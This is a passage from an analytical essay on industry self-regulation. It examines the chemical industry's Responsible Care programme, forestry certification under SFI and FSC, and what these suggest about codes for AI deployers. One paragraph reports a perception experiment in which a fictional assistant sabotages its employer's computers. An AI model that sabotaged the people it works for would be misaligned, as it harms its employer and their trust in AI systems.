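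The improvement came from accidents at member firms, which did less harm to the rest of the industry after Responsible Care began. Once Barnett and King accounted for this, they found no significant evidence of a wider benefit from the programme. They also did not find that members were better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident.

These results fit the theory of a shared reputation much better than the theory of a valuable label, at least in how investors reacted. Members contained the damage from their own accidents, which benefited even firms that had not joined. Members made up only 17% of the observations of firms not at fault, but 74% of the observations followed an accident at a member firm. An association may therefore protect an industry's reputation without recruiting most of its firms, if it has the ones whose accidents make the news.

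### Repairing a reputation without changing conduct

The study measured how much an accident hurt other firms' share prices, not how often accidents happened, so it doesn't show that Responsible Care made members safer. Earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members.

Barnett and King suggest that communication made the difference. The first part of Responsible Care required members to explain their risks to local officials and residents. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had visited an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, although he still expected accidents. People who already understand a danger learn less from each new accident, so they have less reason to think worse of other plants.

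This openness can be valuable to a plant's neighbours. It is also a change in what companies do, though not the one most people would expect from a safety code.

Publicity may even weaken the case for safeguards. If the 50 firms ran a campaign so successful that an incident at one of them no longer hurt the others, an incident would cost the industry £10 million instead of £59 million. The industry's saving from each safeguard would fall from £1.18 million to £0.2 million. The safeguard would still cost £0.5 million, so the firms would no longer have a collective reason to require it, even though the people harmed by an incident would be no better off.

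Share prices reflect what investors expect a firm to earn, so a fall might come from fear of regulation, lost customers or more expensive insurance. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated. Their explanation is plausible, but share prices would look much the same if the association had only become better at reassuring investors after a member's accident.

The timing is also less conclusive than it looks, because all the firms lived through the same events and there was no similar industry without a code for comparison. Memories of Bhopal might simply have faded. The researchers found no significant effect of the time since Bhopal, but that effect is hard to separate from the periods they were comparing. The 30,751 observations came from only 92 accidents, and just 4% of them came from before Bhopal, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.1% rests on rather few early accidents.

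Barnett and King take no position on whether losses of this size led companies to create Responsible Care. They think managers feared a larger accident, which seems reasonable after Bhopal.

### Do AI deployers share a reputation?

For AI, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read about a failure, then give their opinions. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the most relevant ones, 13 studies with 3,724 participants.

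In one experiment, participants read a news story about the state of Arkansas wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Participants also saw algorithms as more alike than people are, which appeared to explain the difference.

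Two employers that each use a screening tool are in a similar position. A failure at one makes people more suspicious of the other, even though they may use different software. If both bought the same tool from the same vendor, that suspicion would be reasonable.

The studies are limited evidence of a reputation commons. They concern government agencies, and their main comparisons are between algorithmic and human failures, without a control group that read about no failure. They show that people generalise more from algorithmic failures than from human ones, but not how much one failure damages trust overall. In a further study, a scandal carried over more strongly between algorithms (5.14) than between brands (4.21). Deployers may therefore share the reputation of the technology more than that of their industry.

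*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) provides more direct evidence of this. In its second experiment, with 684 participants, an assistant named Ezal either sabotaged its employer's computers or did its work normally. The sabotage made participants think worse of AI systems in general when Ezal was an AI, but did not affect their view of humans in general when Ezal was human. However, deliberate sabotage is very different from a screening tool making errors.

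Longoni and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when participants read either that the algorithms differed from one another or that a human oversaw the decision. An association could use either message to protect its members. Human oversight would be a sensible requirement for a code, but the participants responded to a description of oversight, so employers could get the same benefit by advertising human review that hardly takes place. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that this is a realistic worry.

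### Who gets the blame?

A deployer's incentive to support a code also depends on whether people blame the deployer, the vendor or the AI itself. Recent studies are inconsistent on whom people blame, partly because the studies divide up the parties differently.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company offering it (the party closest to a vendor). About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The jurors then learned that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and divided the fault again.

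The company often did not absorb all of the AI's share of the blame. One juror originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror assigned 12% to the victim, 47% to the company, 41% to the user and none to the AI, so the company took on only 7 of the AI's 15 points. Some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or user in 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI. But that figure counts cases like this one, where the juror only scaled up the original shares. The victim or user received more blame than scaling alone would give them in 27% of cases.

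In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the human user less harshly when the scenario also included a developer, while their judgement of the AI barely changed. The researchers had in mind users who prompt a system, but the user is also the closest match for an employer that buys an AI tool. The results suggest that such an employer can't count on the vendor to take all the blame, but may be judged less harshly if people know that a vendor was involved.

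Studies of companies have also produced mixed results. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which people blamed service robots less than the firms deploying them. Longoni and colleagues cite a finding that people think less badly of a brand when an algorithm causes harm than when a person does. If the second finding holds for deployers, they have less to lose from their own failures, and so less reason to pay for safeguards individually.

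Bad news about AI could also hurt every deployer's business, even if people still hold the right company responsible for each incident. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 of their 815 participants articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users, or to developers and deployers, whom the survey grouped together.

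The table applies these possibilities to the 50-firm model, in which the safeguard costs £0.5 million. All the figures are invented. The last row is based on 500 deployers in ten industries of equal size.

| Whom the public turns against | Loss to the firm at fault | Loss to each other firm in its industry | Firm's saving from the safeguard | Industry's saving | Is an industry code worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
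| All firms in the industry that use AI | £10m | £1m | £0.20m | £1.18m | Yes |
| Only the firm at fault | £10m | None | £0.20m | £0.20m | No |
| Mainly the vendor | £3m | None | £0.06m | £0.06m | No |
| Everyone who uses AI | £10m | £0.1m | £0.20m | £0.30m | No, but a code for all ten industries would be |

If the public turns only against the firm at fault, firms have no shared reputation to protect. A firm acting alone would buy the safeguard only if an incident cost it more than £25 million. If people mainly blame the vendor, deployers have little reason to restrain themselves. But firms that share a vendor may suffer together, which gives them a reason to negotiate jointly for better products.

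The last row may be the closest to the experiments by Manoli and colleagues. The safeguard saves deployers in all ten industries a total of about £1.2 million, but only £0.3 million of that goes to the firm's own industry. A recruiters' association would pay the full cost of its members' safeguards, while hospitals, banks and insurers would get most of the benefit. Failures in those industries would also still harm its members, however strict its own code was.

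## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

Responsible Care seems to have limited the damage that one chemical company's accident did to the share prices of others. Several teams of researchers have also compared pollution and accidents at member companies with those at other American chemical companies between 1987 and 2010. They found no sign that the programme made members cleaner, and some evidence that it made them dirtier. It may have prevented accidents in its early years. The association later added compulsory outside audits, which had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents.

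### What members had to do

The programme followed a decade in which the industry's reputation collapsed. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to figures that King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, take from the industry's own association. The association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which produced more than half of the industry's output. From October 1989 all of them had to adopt Responsible Care as a condition of membership. (The association itself dates the programme to October 1988.)

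The programme consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Three of the codes dealt with pollution, employees' health and safety, and process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). The others covered transport, the safe use of products by customers, and emergency planning with the surrounding community.

Responsible Care's codes were mostly input rules. Members had to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but they set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", preferably by creating less waste in the first place, but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

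Each year members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone for non-compliance when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it often limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

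The association relied on embarrassment instead. Chief executives met regularly, and those from leading companies put pressure on those whose companies were falling behind.

Outsiders had less success getting answers. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, which is about 19 of the 192 plants. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

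### Dirtier firms joined and improved more slowly

King and Lenox could measure members' pollution because American law requires larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and calculated how far each plant was above or below that level.

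Firms that emitted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, and so were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. Members also tended to be larger and better known. The dirtier firms may have joined for advice on cutting pollution or for protection from criticism. King and Lenox treat their membership as a sign of adverse selection. But a programme meant to clean up an industry needs the dirtiest firms to join, so their membership alone is not evidence against the programme.

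Members' performance after joining matters more. In the main model, members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996, relative to what was normal for their type of plant. Because members might have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture, the researchers also ran a model with fixed effects, which compares each firm with itself at other times. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second estimate relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The number of members in the sample rose from 130 to 160.

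Another comparison used total emissions and included the years before the programme. Members and non-members cut their emissions at about the same rate until 1990. After that, non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2, and this gap remained significant with fixed effects. A comparison of plants instead of firms, also with fixed effects, found that yearly reductions grew by about 11 points for members and about 19 for non-members.

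This is the difference-in-differences method, and the similar rates before 1990 make it more convincing here, although three years of data is a short record. The method still can't show why the groups diverged. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it and so put them under more pressure to improve. If so, some of the good Responsible Care did shows up in the comparison as failure. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade.

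### Did membership itself increase pollution?

A draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* criticises these results on two grounds. First, the main model does not account for firms choosing whether to join. Second, King and Lenox estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from a figure in the pollution reports meant to show how production had changed, but companies filled it in inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

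The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It uses instrumental variables because firms choose whether to join. For firms with several plants, the instruments are the characteristics of a firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to cut pollution in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it is already doing some of what membership requires. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about Louisiana has changed.

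The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution among all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was enough to cancel three to four years of that decline.

That estimate is valid only if the New Jersey plant had no other influence on the Louisiana one. If Dow copied cleaner methods from one to the other, the study would understate the harm from membership. If Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana to escape the local pressure, the study would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to Responsible Care. For the full sample, which included firms with only one plant, the researchers relied partly on whether a firm had belonged to the association before the programme began. This seems weaker, because long-standing members may well have differed from other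 firms in other ways.

King and Lenox suggest that joining Responsible Care could increase a company's pollution because membership works like insurance. A company that can point to its membership after a mishap has less to fear from critics, so it may put less effort into prevention. Some evidence suggests that members did face less scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. But these were workplace safety inspections, so they are only indirect evidence about pollution.

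Members may instead have kept better records, which would be less troubling. The companies estimate and report their own releases, so if joining led them to measure more thoroughly, their reported pollution would rise even if their actual pollution did not. King and Lenox raise a version of this problem.

The two studies used different methods, and both found that members did not become cleaner than comparable non-members, so that finding seems fairly secure. The evidence that the programme made members dirtier is weaker, and the 15.9% figure is more precise than the method justifies.

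### Accidents

The same two economists found a more favourable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 per 100.

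The study counted an accident if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Such accidents are harder to overlook than a slow release of solvent, and companies have to report them to the federal workplace safety agency. They are also rare, with only 304 in the whole study.

Member plants had more accidents than non-member plants. The favourable result comes from an estimate that they would have had even more without the programme. The table gives the figures from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

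| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-member plants, recorded | Member plants, recorded | Member plants, as modelled | Member plants without the programme, as modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Process safety accidents and those related to the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

According to the model, member plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members if they had stayed outside the programme. Members did tend to be larger and to do more dangerous work, but that is a big difference for those traits to explain.

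The last column also contains an impossible result. Process safety and code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, yet the model predicts 6.70 of them and only 4.31 accidents in total. Each row is a separate estimate, and with so few accidents the margins of error are wide. The main effect is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant.

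The smaller estimate is easier to believe. By that estimate, members would have had 2.25 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, 0.66 more than the 1.59 recorded, so it prevented roughly 29% of their accidents. But matching only accounts for differences that the researchers measured. If some members took safety more seriously for reasons unrelated to the code, the estimate would include accidents they would have avoided anyway.

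The larger estimate uses an instrumental variable to try to solve that problem, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that were hazardous air pollutants. The researchers reasoned that firms with a high share "may as well join" for the good publicity, since the law already required them to install equipment to control these pollutants. Li and colleagues used the same measure in their 2014 paper but expected the opposite, that firms already paying for the equipment would be reluctant to take on more costs. An instrument can work in either direction, but this one is less reassuring because the two teams disagree about why it should work.

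Any benefit from the programme may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar model on accidents between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. They suggest that the early members may have gained the most or that the rest of the industry caught up. In 1992 the federal government introduced process safety rules for members and non-members alike, which could help explain why any gap closed.

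### The association adds outside audits

By 2002 the association had its own doubts about the programme. Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the association, explained in *Quality Digest* in 2006 that as government regulation caught up, the share of the programme that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002. Performance had also levelled off in some areas. Outsiders gave the programme little support, and some were calling for independent oversight.

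In the 1990s, the association tried a voluntary system in which companies reviewed one another, and more than 60% of members took part. It later decided to make third-party certification compulsory, which members debated intensely. Some feared that audits would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and others pointed out that nobody had clearly shown that such systems improved performance. The industry was also in a downturn, and few companies wanted to pay for another audit.

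The certification requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first certification, which they must renew every three years. Auditors visit the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and check its management system against one of two standards. One adds 27 requirements to ISO 14001, the international environmental standard. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* describes the other as a cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving. Because auditors check the management system, they can certify that a company has a sound procedure for reducing its emissions even if those emissions are high.

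Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared member and non-member plants before and after the change. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both results held when the researchers accounted for firms' choice to join.

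These studies could have missed a modest improvement. The 2014 version of Li and colleagues' study covered more plants than the published one but recorded only 150 accidents in 16 years, with none at member plants in 2004 or 2009. An effect is also harder to see because members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, so some may have improved before 2005, while others did not have their first audit until 2007. The researchers also had to guess which firms were members between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to tell them.

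The objection that certification might produce more paperwork than improvement looks reasonable in hindsight. Auditors checked whether members had the right systems, which members may well have had already. Nobody has tested a version in which auditors check the pollution itself.

Canada's chemical industry association agreed in February 2026 to adopt the American certification model, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026). In Europe, Cefic's *Responsible Care Management Framework* still recommends that companies assess themselves, and outside verification exists only in some countries. The European programme is therefore closer to the American programme of the 1990s than to today's.

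### The association's own figures

The association's own figures are much more positive. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that serious process safety events at members have fallen by 24% since 2017, and employees' injury and illness rate by 26%. It also reports more than 2,000 third-party audits of members' plants since 2004. The council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) says that members are five times safer than American manufacturing and three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole.

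These improvements may be real, but the figures can't show that Responsible Care caused them. The falls since 2017 have no comparison group, so they can't show whether non-members improved just as fast. The comparisons with other companies don't account for selection, and large chemical companies might have safer workplaces than small ones under any code.

The claim that members are three times safer and the finding that member plants had more accidents can both be true. The association counts injuries per worker, most of them fairly minor, while Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted serious accidents per plant in an earlier period. A large plant can have few injuries per worker and still be more likely than a small one to have an explosion.

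Member companies supply most of the data, and the American Chemistry Council states on its page *Individual Member Company Performance Reporting* that it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the figures. The 2025 edition of the council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers* reported a 35% fall in transport incidents since 2017, but the 2026 edition reported a 26% fall. If both use the same 2017 total, incidents rose by about 14% between the two editions.

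The association publishes individual companies' figures for measures such as water use and emissions of two common air pollutants, sulphur oxides and nitrogen oxides. It does not publish company figures for toxic releases, on which the academic studies found that members did no better than non-members.

The association also lobbies for its members, which puts it in an awkward position when someone asks it to punish them. Twenty-one state legislators asked it in 2012 to expel three makers of flame retardants, after the Chicago Tribune reported that the industry had misrepresented the science on these chemicals. According to Painting & Coating Industry's *State Legislators Speak Out on Chemical Industry Tactics* (2012), the association responded by calling for reform of the federal law on toxic chemicals and defending the three companies. It said they had "great confidence in their chemistries"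 and would publish their evidence and consider further tests.

Its most substantial answer to critics was probably the decision to require audits. Phillips's account concedes much of what they had been arguing.

### Why accidents might fall while pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents is cheap and profitable for a company, while cutting pollution is expensive and brings it little. They did not test this explanation directly, so it remains an inference, but it can be put more exactly. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of some harm by *q*. If the harm occurs, the company loses *L* and everyone else loses *E*. The precaution pays for the company when

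*qL* > *c*,

but it is worth taking for society as a whole when

*q*(*L* + *E*) > *c*.

A chemical accident has a large *L*. The researchers' presentation cites an average of $26 million in property damage. On their smaller estimate, the programme lowered a plant's yearly chance of an accident by 0.66 percentage points. At $26 million per accident, that would have saved the company about $170,000 per plant a year, so a safety programme that cost less would pay for itself. However, many accidents in the study were probably less costly than that average.

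The researchers think companies need a code to do something profitable because senior managers are busy with other things and neglect safety. They argue that the programme forces managers to pay attention, since the chief executive has to sign a report every year and face other chief executives at meetings. Once managers care, the workers need little persuading, because they are the ones who would get hurt.

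Pollution has a small *L* and a large *E*. Many of the toxic chemicals in the studies were legal to release, so a company gained little by cutting them, and doing so often meant buying new equipment. The people who breathed them in suffered most of the harm. Drawing managers' attention to the problem does not change these incentives, and a careful manager might conclude that the company should change nothing.

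This explanation fits the later evidence reasonably well. If safety measures pay for themselves, non-members have reason to adopt them too, and the advantage of membership should fade, as it seems to have done after 1995.

Visibility may also be part of the reason. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, observed that people can easily trace a chemical disaster to a particular plant and its owner. The association's chief executive, Chris Jahn, told an interviewer that any incident in the industry "gives us a black eye", even when the company is not a member (Chemycal). Routine emissions rarely attract such attention. But American plants had to publish their toxic releases, so anyone could look up who was responsible, and that was apparently not enough to make members cut pollution faster than other firms.

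The contrast may also be partly an illusion, because the two studies used different instruments and the accident result is fragile. If members reported their emissions more thoroughly after joining, the programme would look worse on pollution, but the count of deaths would be unaffected. The difference in who bears the cost is the most plausible explanation, but the pattern it explains is uncertain.

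### Which AI failures are like accidents?

This applies to AI deployers only by analogy, since nobody has tested an AI code in this way. The useful question is who bears the loss when a system fails. If an airline's chatbot promises customers refunds that the airline must honour, the airline itself loses the money. But if a recruiter's screening tool wrongly rejects some disabled applicants, the recruiter still fills its vacancies, and the applicants never learn why they heard nothing.

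| Invented example | Who bears most of the cost? | Would the deployer notice without checking? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot promises refunds that the company must pay | The deployer | Yes | An accident |
| A fraud filter lets large false claims through | The insurer | Usually, once losses rise | An accident |
| A hospital's tool misses a serious illness | The patient, and the hospital if it is liable | Perhaps only after a complaint | Somewhere between |
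| A screening tool shortlists too few disabled applicants | The applicants | No | Pollution |
| A pricing model slightly overcharges one group of customers | The customers | No, and profits may rise | Pollution |

A fairly mild code might help with failures like the first two. An association could require a senior executive at each company to sign an annual report on its AI systems, as executives at chemical companies did, and that might be enough to make managers fix problems that were costing them money. Companies outside the association would probably do the same before long.

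The same report would probably do much less for applicants whom a tool wrongly rejects. Suppose a recruiter would have to spend £10,000 to test its tool, and expects to lose £500 from complaints if it doesn't. Its managers could read the code, understand the problem and still decide against testing. Its staff also have no personal stake, unlike workers in a chemical plant. To prevent this kind of harm, a code would need a measurable limit and some penalty for members who exceeded it.

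The law can change whether a company has a financial reason to prevent a failure. If rejected applicants could easily find out how a tool had treated them and claim compensation, the recruiter's expected loss might rise from £500 to £20,000, and testing would pay for itself. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude for similar reasons that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

Researchers could discover that Responsible Care had not reduced members' pollution only because the law required every large plant to report its pollution, whether or not it belonged to the association. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public register records how often employers' screening tools wrongly reject people, so an AI code could fail in the same way without anyone being able to show it.

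## What changed when forestry codes had to compete?

Responsible Care had no direct rival in its early years, but the forestry industry's code had one from the start. The American Forest & Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. A year earlier, environmental groups had helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which offered a label under rules the industry did not control. Once large buyers began to ask for FSC wood, SFI adopted compulsory outside audits and separated from the association. It is much less clear whether forests benefited. Most of the best studies concern FSC and found little effect on deforestation, and none isolates the effect of the association's own code.

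### Two labels for American wood

FSC began as a substitute for government action. In the late 1980s, European consumers boycotted tropical timber, which hurt responsible loggers as much as destructive ones, according to *Forest Management Certification* (Sample, 2000). Trade rules prevented governments from favouring sustainably produced wood, and the 1992 Earth Summit produced only non-binding principles on forests. The World Wide Fund for Nature then brought environmental groups and forestry companies together to create FSC, in which environmental, social and economic interests have equal votes. If independent auditors visit a forest and find that it meets FSC's rules, its owner can put FSC's label on the wood.

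The American industry needed to repair its reputation. Nash reports that about 55% of people in the industry's own polling believed it did not practise sustainable forestry. In 1990 the federal government had listed the northern spotted owl as threatened, which ended logging on about 9 million acres. The association told Sample that, according to its survey, the industry "doesn't have a communications problem, it has a behavior problem".

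Its first response was a fairly loose code. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* (2011) says that industry representatives wrote SFI without outsiders, and that companies could choose which criteria to measure and could report their own compliance. The American Forest & Paper Association's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999) openly states that the main purpose was to measurably improve private forests and that a secondary one was to improve the political climate for forestry.

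### How SFI came to resemble its rival

The association tightened the programme in stages. In 1996 it made SFI a condition of membership. In 1998 it turned the principles into a formal standard, opened the programme to non-members for a fee and let companies hire outside auditors. Sample credits a panel of outside experts with persuading the association to make the 1998 changes. According to Meidinger (2001), in *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*, the association had argued that a company's own commitment should be enough, but seemed to be retreating from that position as it recognised that self-certification had little credibility. By 2000 companies had audited, or promised to audit, 20 million of the programme's 57.5 million acres.

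Environmental groups then boycotted Home Depot, one of the largest sellers of wood products, and the company responded by stocking FSC-certified wood. At first it accepted only FSC's certificate, despite pressure from the association. In 1999 the company commissioned an independent comparison of the two programmes, and both took part. The report, published in 2001, found that FSC put more emphasis on protecting ecosystems, while SFI put more on the industry's concerns and had more lenient checks.

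The Congressional Research Service concludes that SFI changed largely in response. Outside audits became compulsory, and SFI became a non-profit organisation separate from the association. Products from certified forests could carry its label if every company in the supply chain also had a certificate. The table shows how far the two programmes had converged by 2011.

| | SFI at first | SFI in 2011 | FSC in the US in 2011 |
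|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the rules | The industry | A board split equally between environmental, social and industry interests | A board split equally between environmental, social and economic interests |
| Who chose the board | The association | Existing board members | FSC's members |
| Who checked compliance | The company itself | An accredited outside auditor | An accredited outside auditor |
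| Room to depart from the rules | Companies chose which criteria to measure | Companies could replace or modify indicators if they justified it | Very limited exceptions |
| Certified area in the US | None | 58 million acres | 33 million acres |

FSC changed too. It revised its standard, strengthened its checks on auditors and created programmes for smaller landowners, who had struggled to afford certification.

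Competition doesn't explain everything the association did. It made SFI compulsory for members in 1996, before the boycott of Home Depot. The chemical industry's association also eventually required outside audits, although no environmental group had set up a rival to Responsible Care.

But Responsible Care faced a kind of competition too. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates. Nash reports that the chemical association tried to convince the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least equivalent. Ford was sceptical of its checks and insisted on an independent audit. In both industries, some of the pressure for outside audits came from large customers that could ask for a different certificate.

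### What critics still found weak

Some of SFI's rules concern procedures more than results. For example, SFI might require a company to set up a programme to minimise ecological damage, while FSC would be more likely to set a requirement for the forest itself. But SFI was stricter in some respects. In 2011 it required companies to correct serious failings before they received a certificate, while FSC gave them up to a year. It also required recertification every three years instead of every five.

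Another weakness was how much wood came from land that participants did not control. In 1998, by the association's own figures, only 29% of participants' raw material came from their own land. The rest came from loggers, dealers, other landowners and other sources. Sample describes this as an unresolved problem, because a mill often could not know how the owner had managed the forest. Participants did have to support training for loggers and send information to landowners, but these measures were a much weaker safeguard than an audit.

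Meidinger noted in 2001 that SFI did not try to cover social justice, while FSC required companies to protect workers and communities. SFI's later standard included worker safety. Meidinger also noted that companies generally pay their own certifiers, which leaves the certifiers' independence open to challenge. This is true under FSC too, so competition between labels does not remove the problem.

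Environmental groups continued to dispute individual certificates. In December 2006 one group accused the timber company Weyerhaeuser of breaching SFI's standards by harming spotted owls, and another asked SFI to withdraw Plum Creek's certificate for breaking forestry laws in Maine, according to BuildingGreen's *Groups Challenge Timber Companies Under SFI Rules*. The main American rating system for green buildings gave credit only for FSC wood, and in 2010 its members voted against accepting other labels.

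### Did expulsion attract better companies?

When SFI became a condition of membership in 1996, the association expelled 15 companies, and 10 more resigned, citing the programme as a reason. The association depended on members' fees, and it had probably lost around a tenth of its membership, since it later had about 200 members. It suspended four more companies over the next two years and terminated one membership in 1999.

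Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested whether such decisions affect who joins. Their *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003) compared SFI and Responsible Care with the chemical distributors' and textile manufacturers' codes, using more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

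Lenox's summary doesn't name the programmes, but the one that attracted dirtier firms is almost certainly Responsible Care, which had expelled nobody. The one that attracted cleaner firms must be SFI or the distributors' code, because only their associations had expelled members.

Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation, and four programmes can't support much more than that. Two of the four had expelled members. If expulsion made no difference, and one programme happened to attract cleaner firms and another dirtier ones, the chance that the first had expelled members and the second had not would be 2/4 × 2/3, or one in three. The programmes also differed in other ways that could affect who joined, including their industries, rules and whether members could opt out.

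Lenox and Nash compared how much firms polluted, which is also an awkward measure for SFI. SFI is mainly about forests, and a company with a clean paper mill may still log badly.

Nash reports that the distributors' association terminated three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused to take part in checks of their written policies, and nine more later because they refused an on-site audit. The timing of the forestry expulsions suggests that most of the 15 companies had likewise not accepted the programme. If so, the expulsions show that these associations would remove members who refused to take part, but not that they would remove members who took part and performed badly.

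### What certification did to forests

The most detailed study comes from Mexico. In *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) compared 64 forests that had held an FSC certificate with 2,946 that never had. They used satellite images to measure how much of each forest disappeared every year from 2001 to 2012.

Certified forests tended to be larger and further from cities, so the researchers matched them with similar uncertified forests in the same region. They then compared how clearing changed within each forest when it gained or lost its certificate. In another test, they compared only forests that had held a certificate at some point, in case those had better managers than the rest.

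None of these comparisons showed a significant effect on deforestation. The main estimates were of 18–33% more clearing under certification, but these differences could easily be chance. In the matched comparison, the margin of error runs from a fall in clearing of perhaps a quarter to a rise of well over half, so the study rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one. The published version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), also found no detectable effect.

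There may have been little deforestation to prevent. Forests in the sample lost only about 0.1% of their area a year, and early efforts to promote certification in Mexico had concentrated on forests that were already well managed. This is the opposite of the selection in Responsible Care. Because the best-managed forests were certified first, a certificate could be a sign of good management while changing very little.

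Results from other countries are mixed. The table is based on Blackman and colleagues' review, which found only six earlier studies of certification's environmental effects that tried to account for selection.

| Country | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Changes over time in matched areas | Less deforestation, but more small gaps in the forest |
| Peru | Matched areas at one time | No reduction in deforestation |
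| Cameroon | Matched areas at one time | No reduction in deforestation |
| Brazil | Matched sites at one time | Minor effects on a range of environmental outcomes |
| Honduras | Statistical controls at one time | More careful practices, but less regrowth of trees |
| Sweden | Inspection records at one time | No fewer breaches of rules protecting valuable habitats |

The Indonesian study has the strongest design of the six because it is the only one that followed forests over time. Its favourable result is a reason not to treat the Mexican finding as conclusive. Certification may reduce deforestation more where forests are under greater threat.

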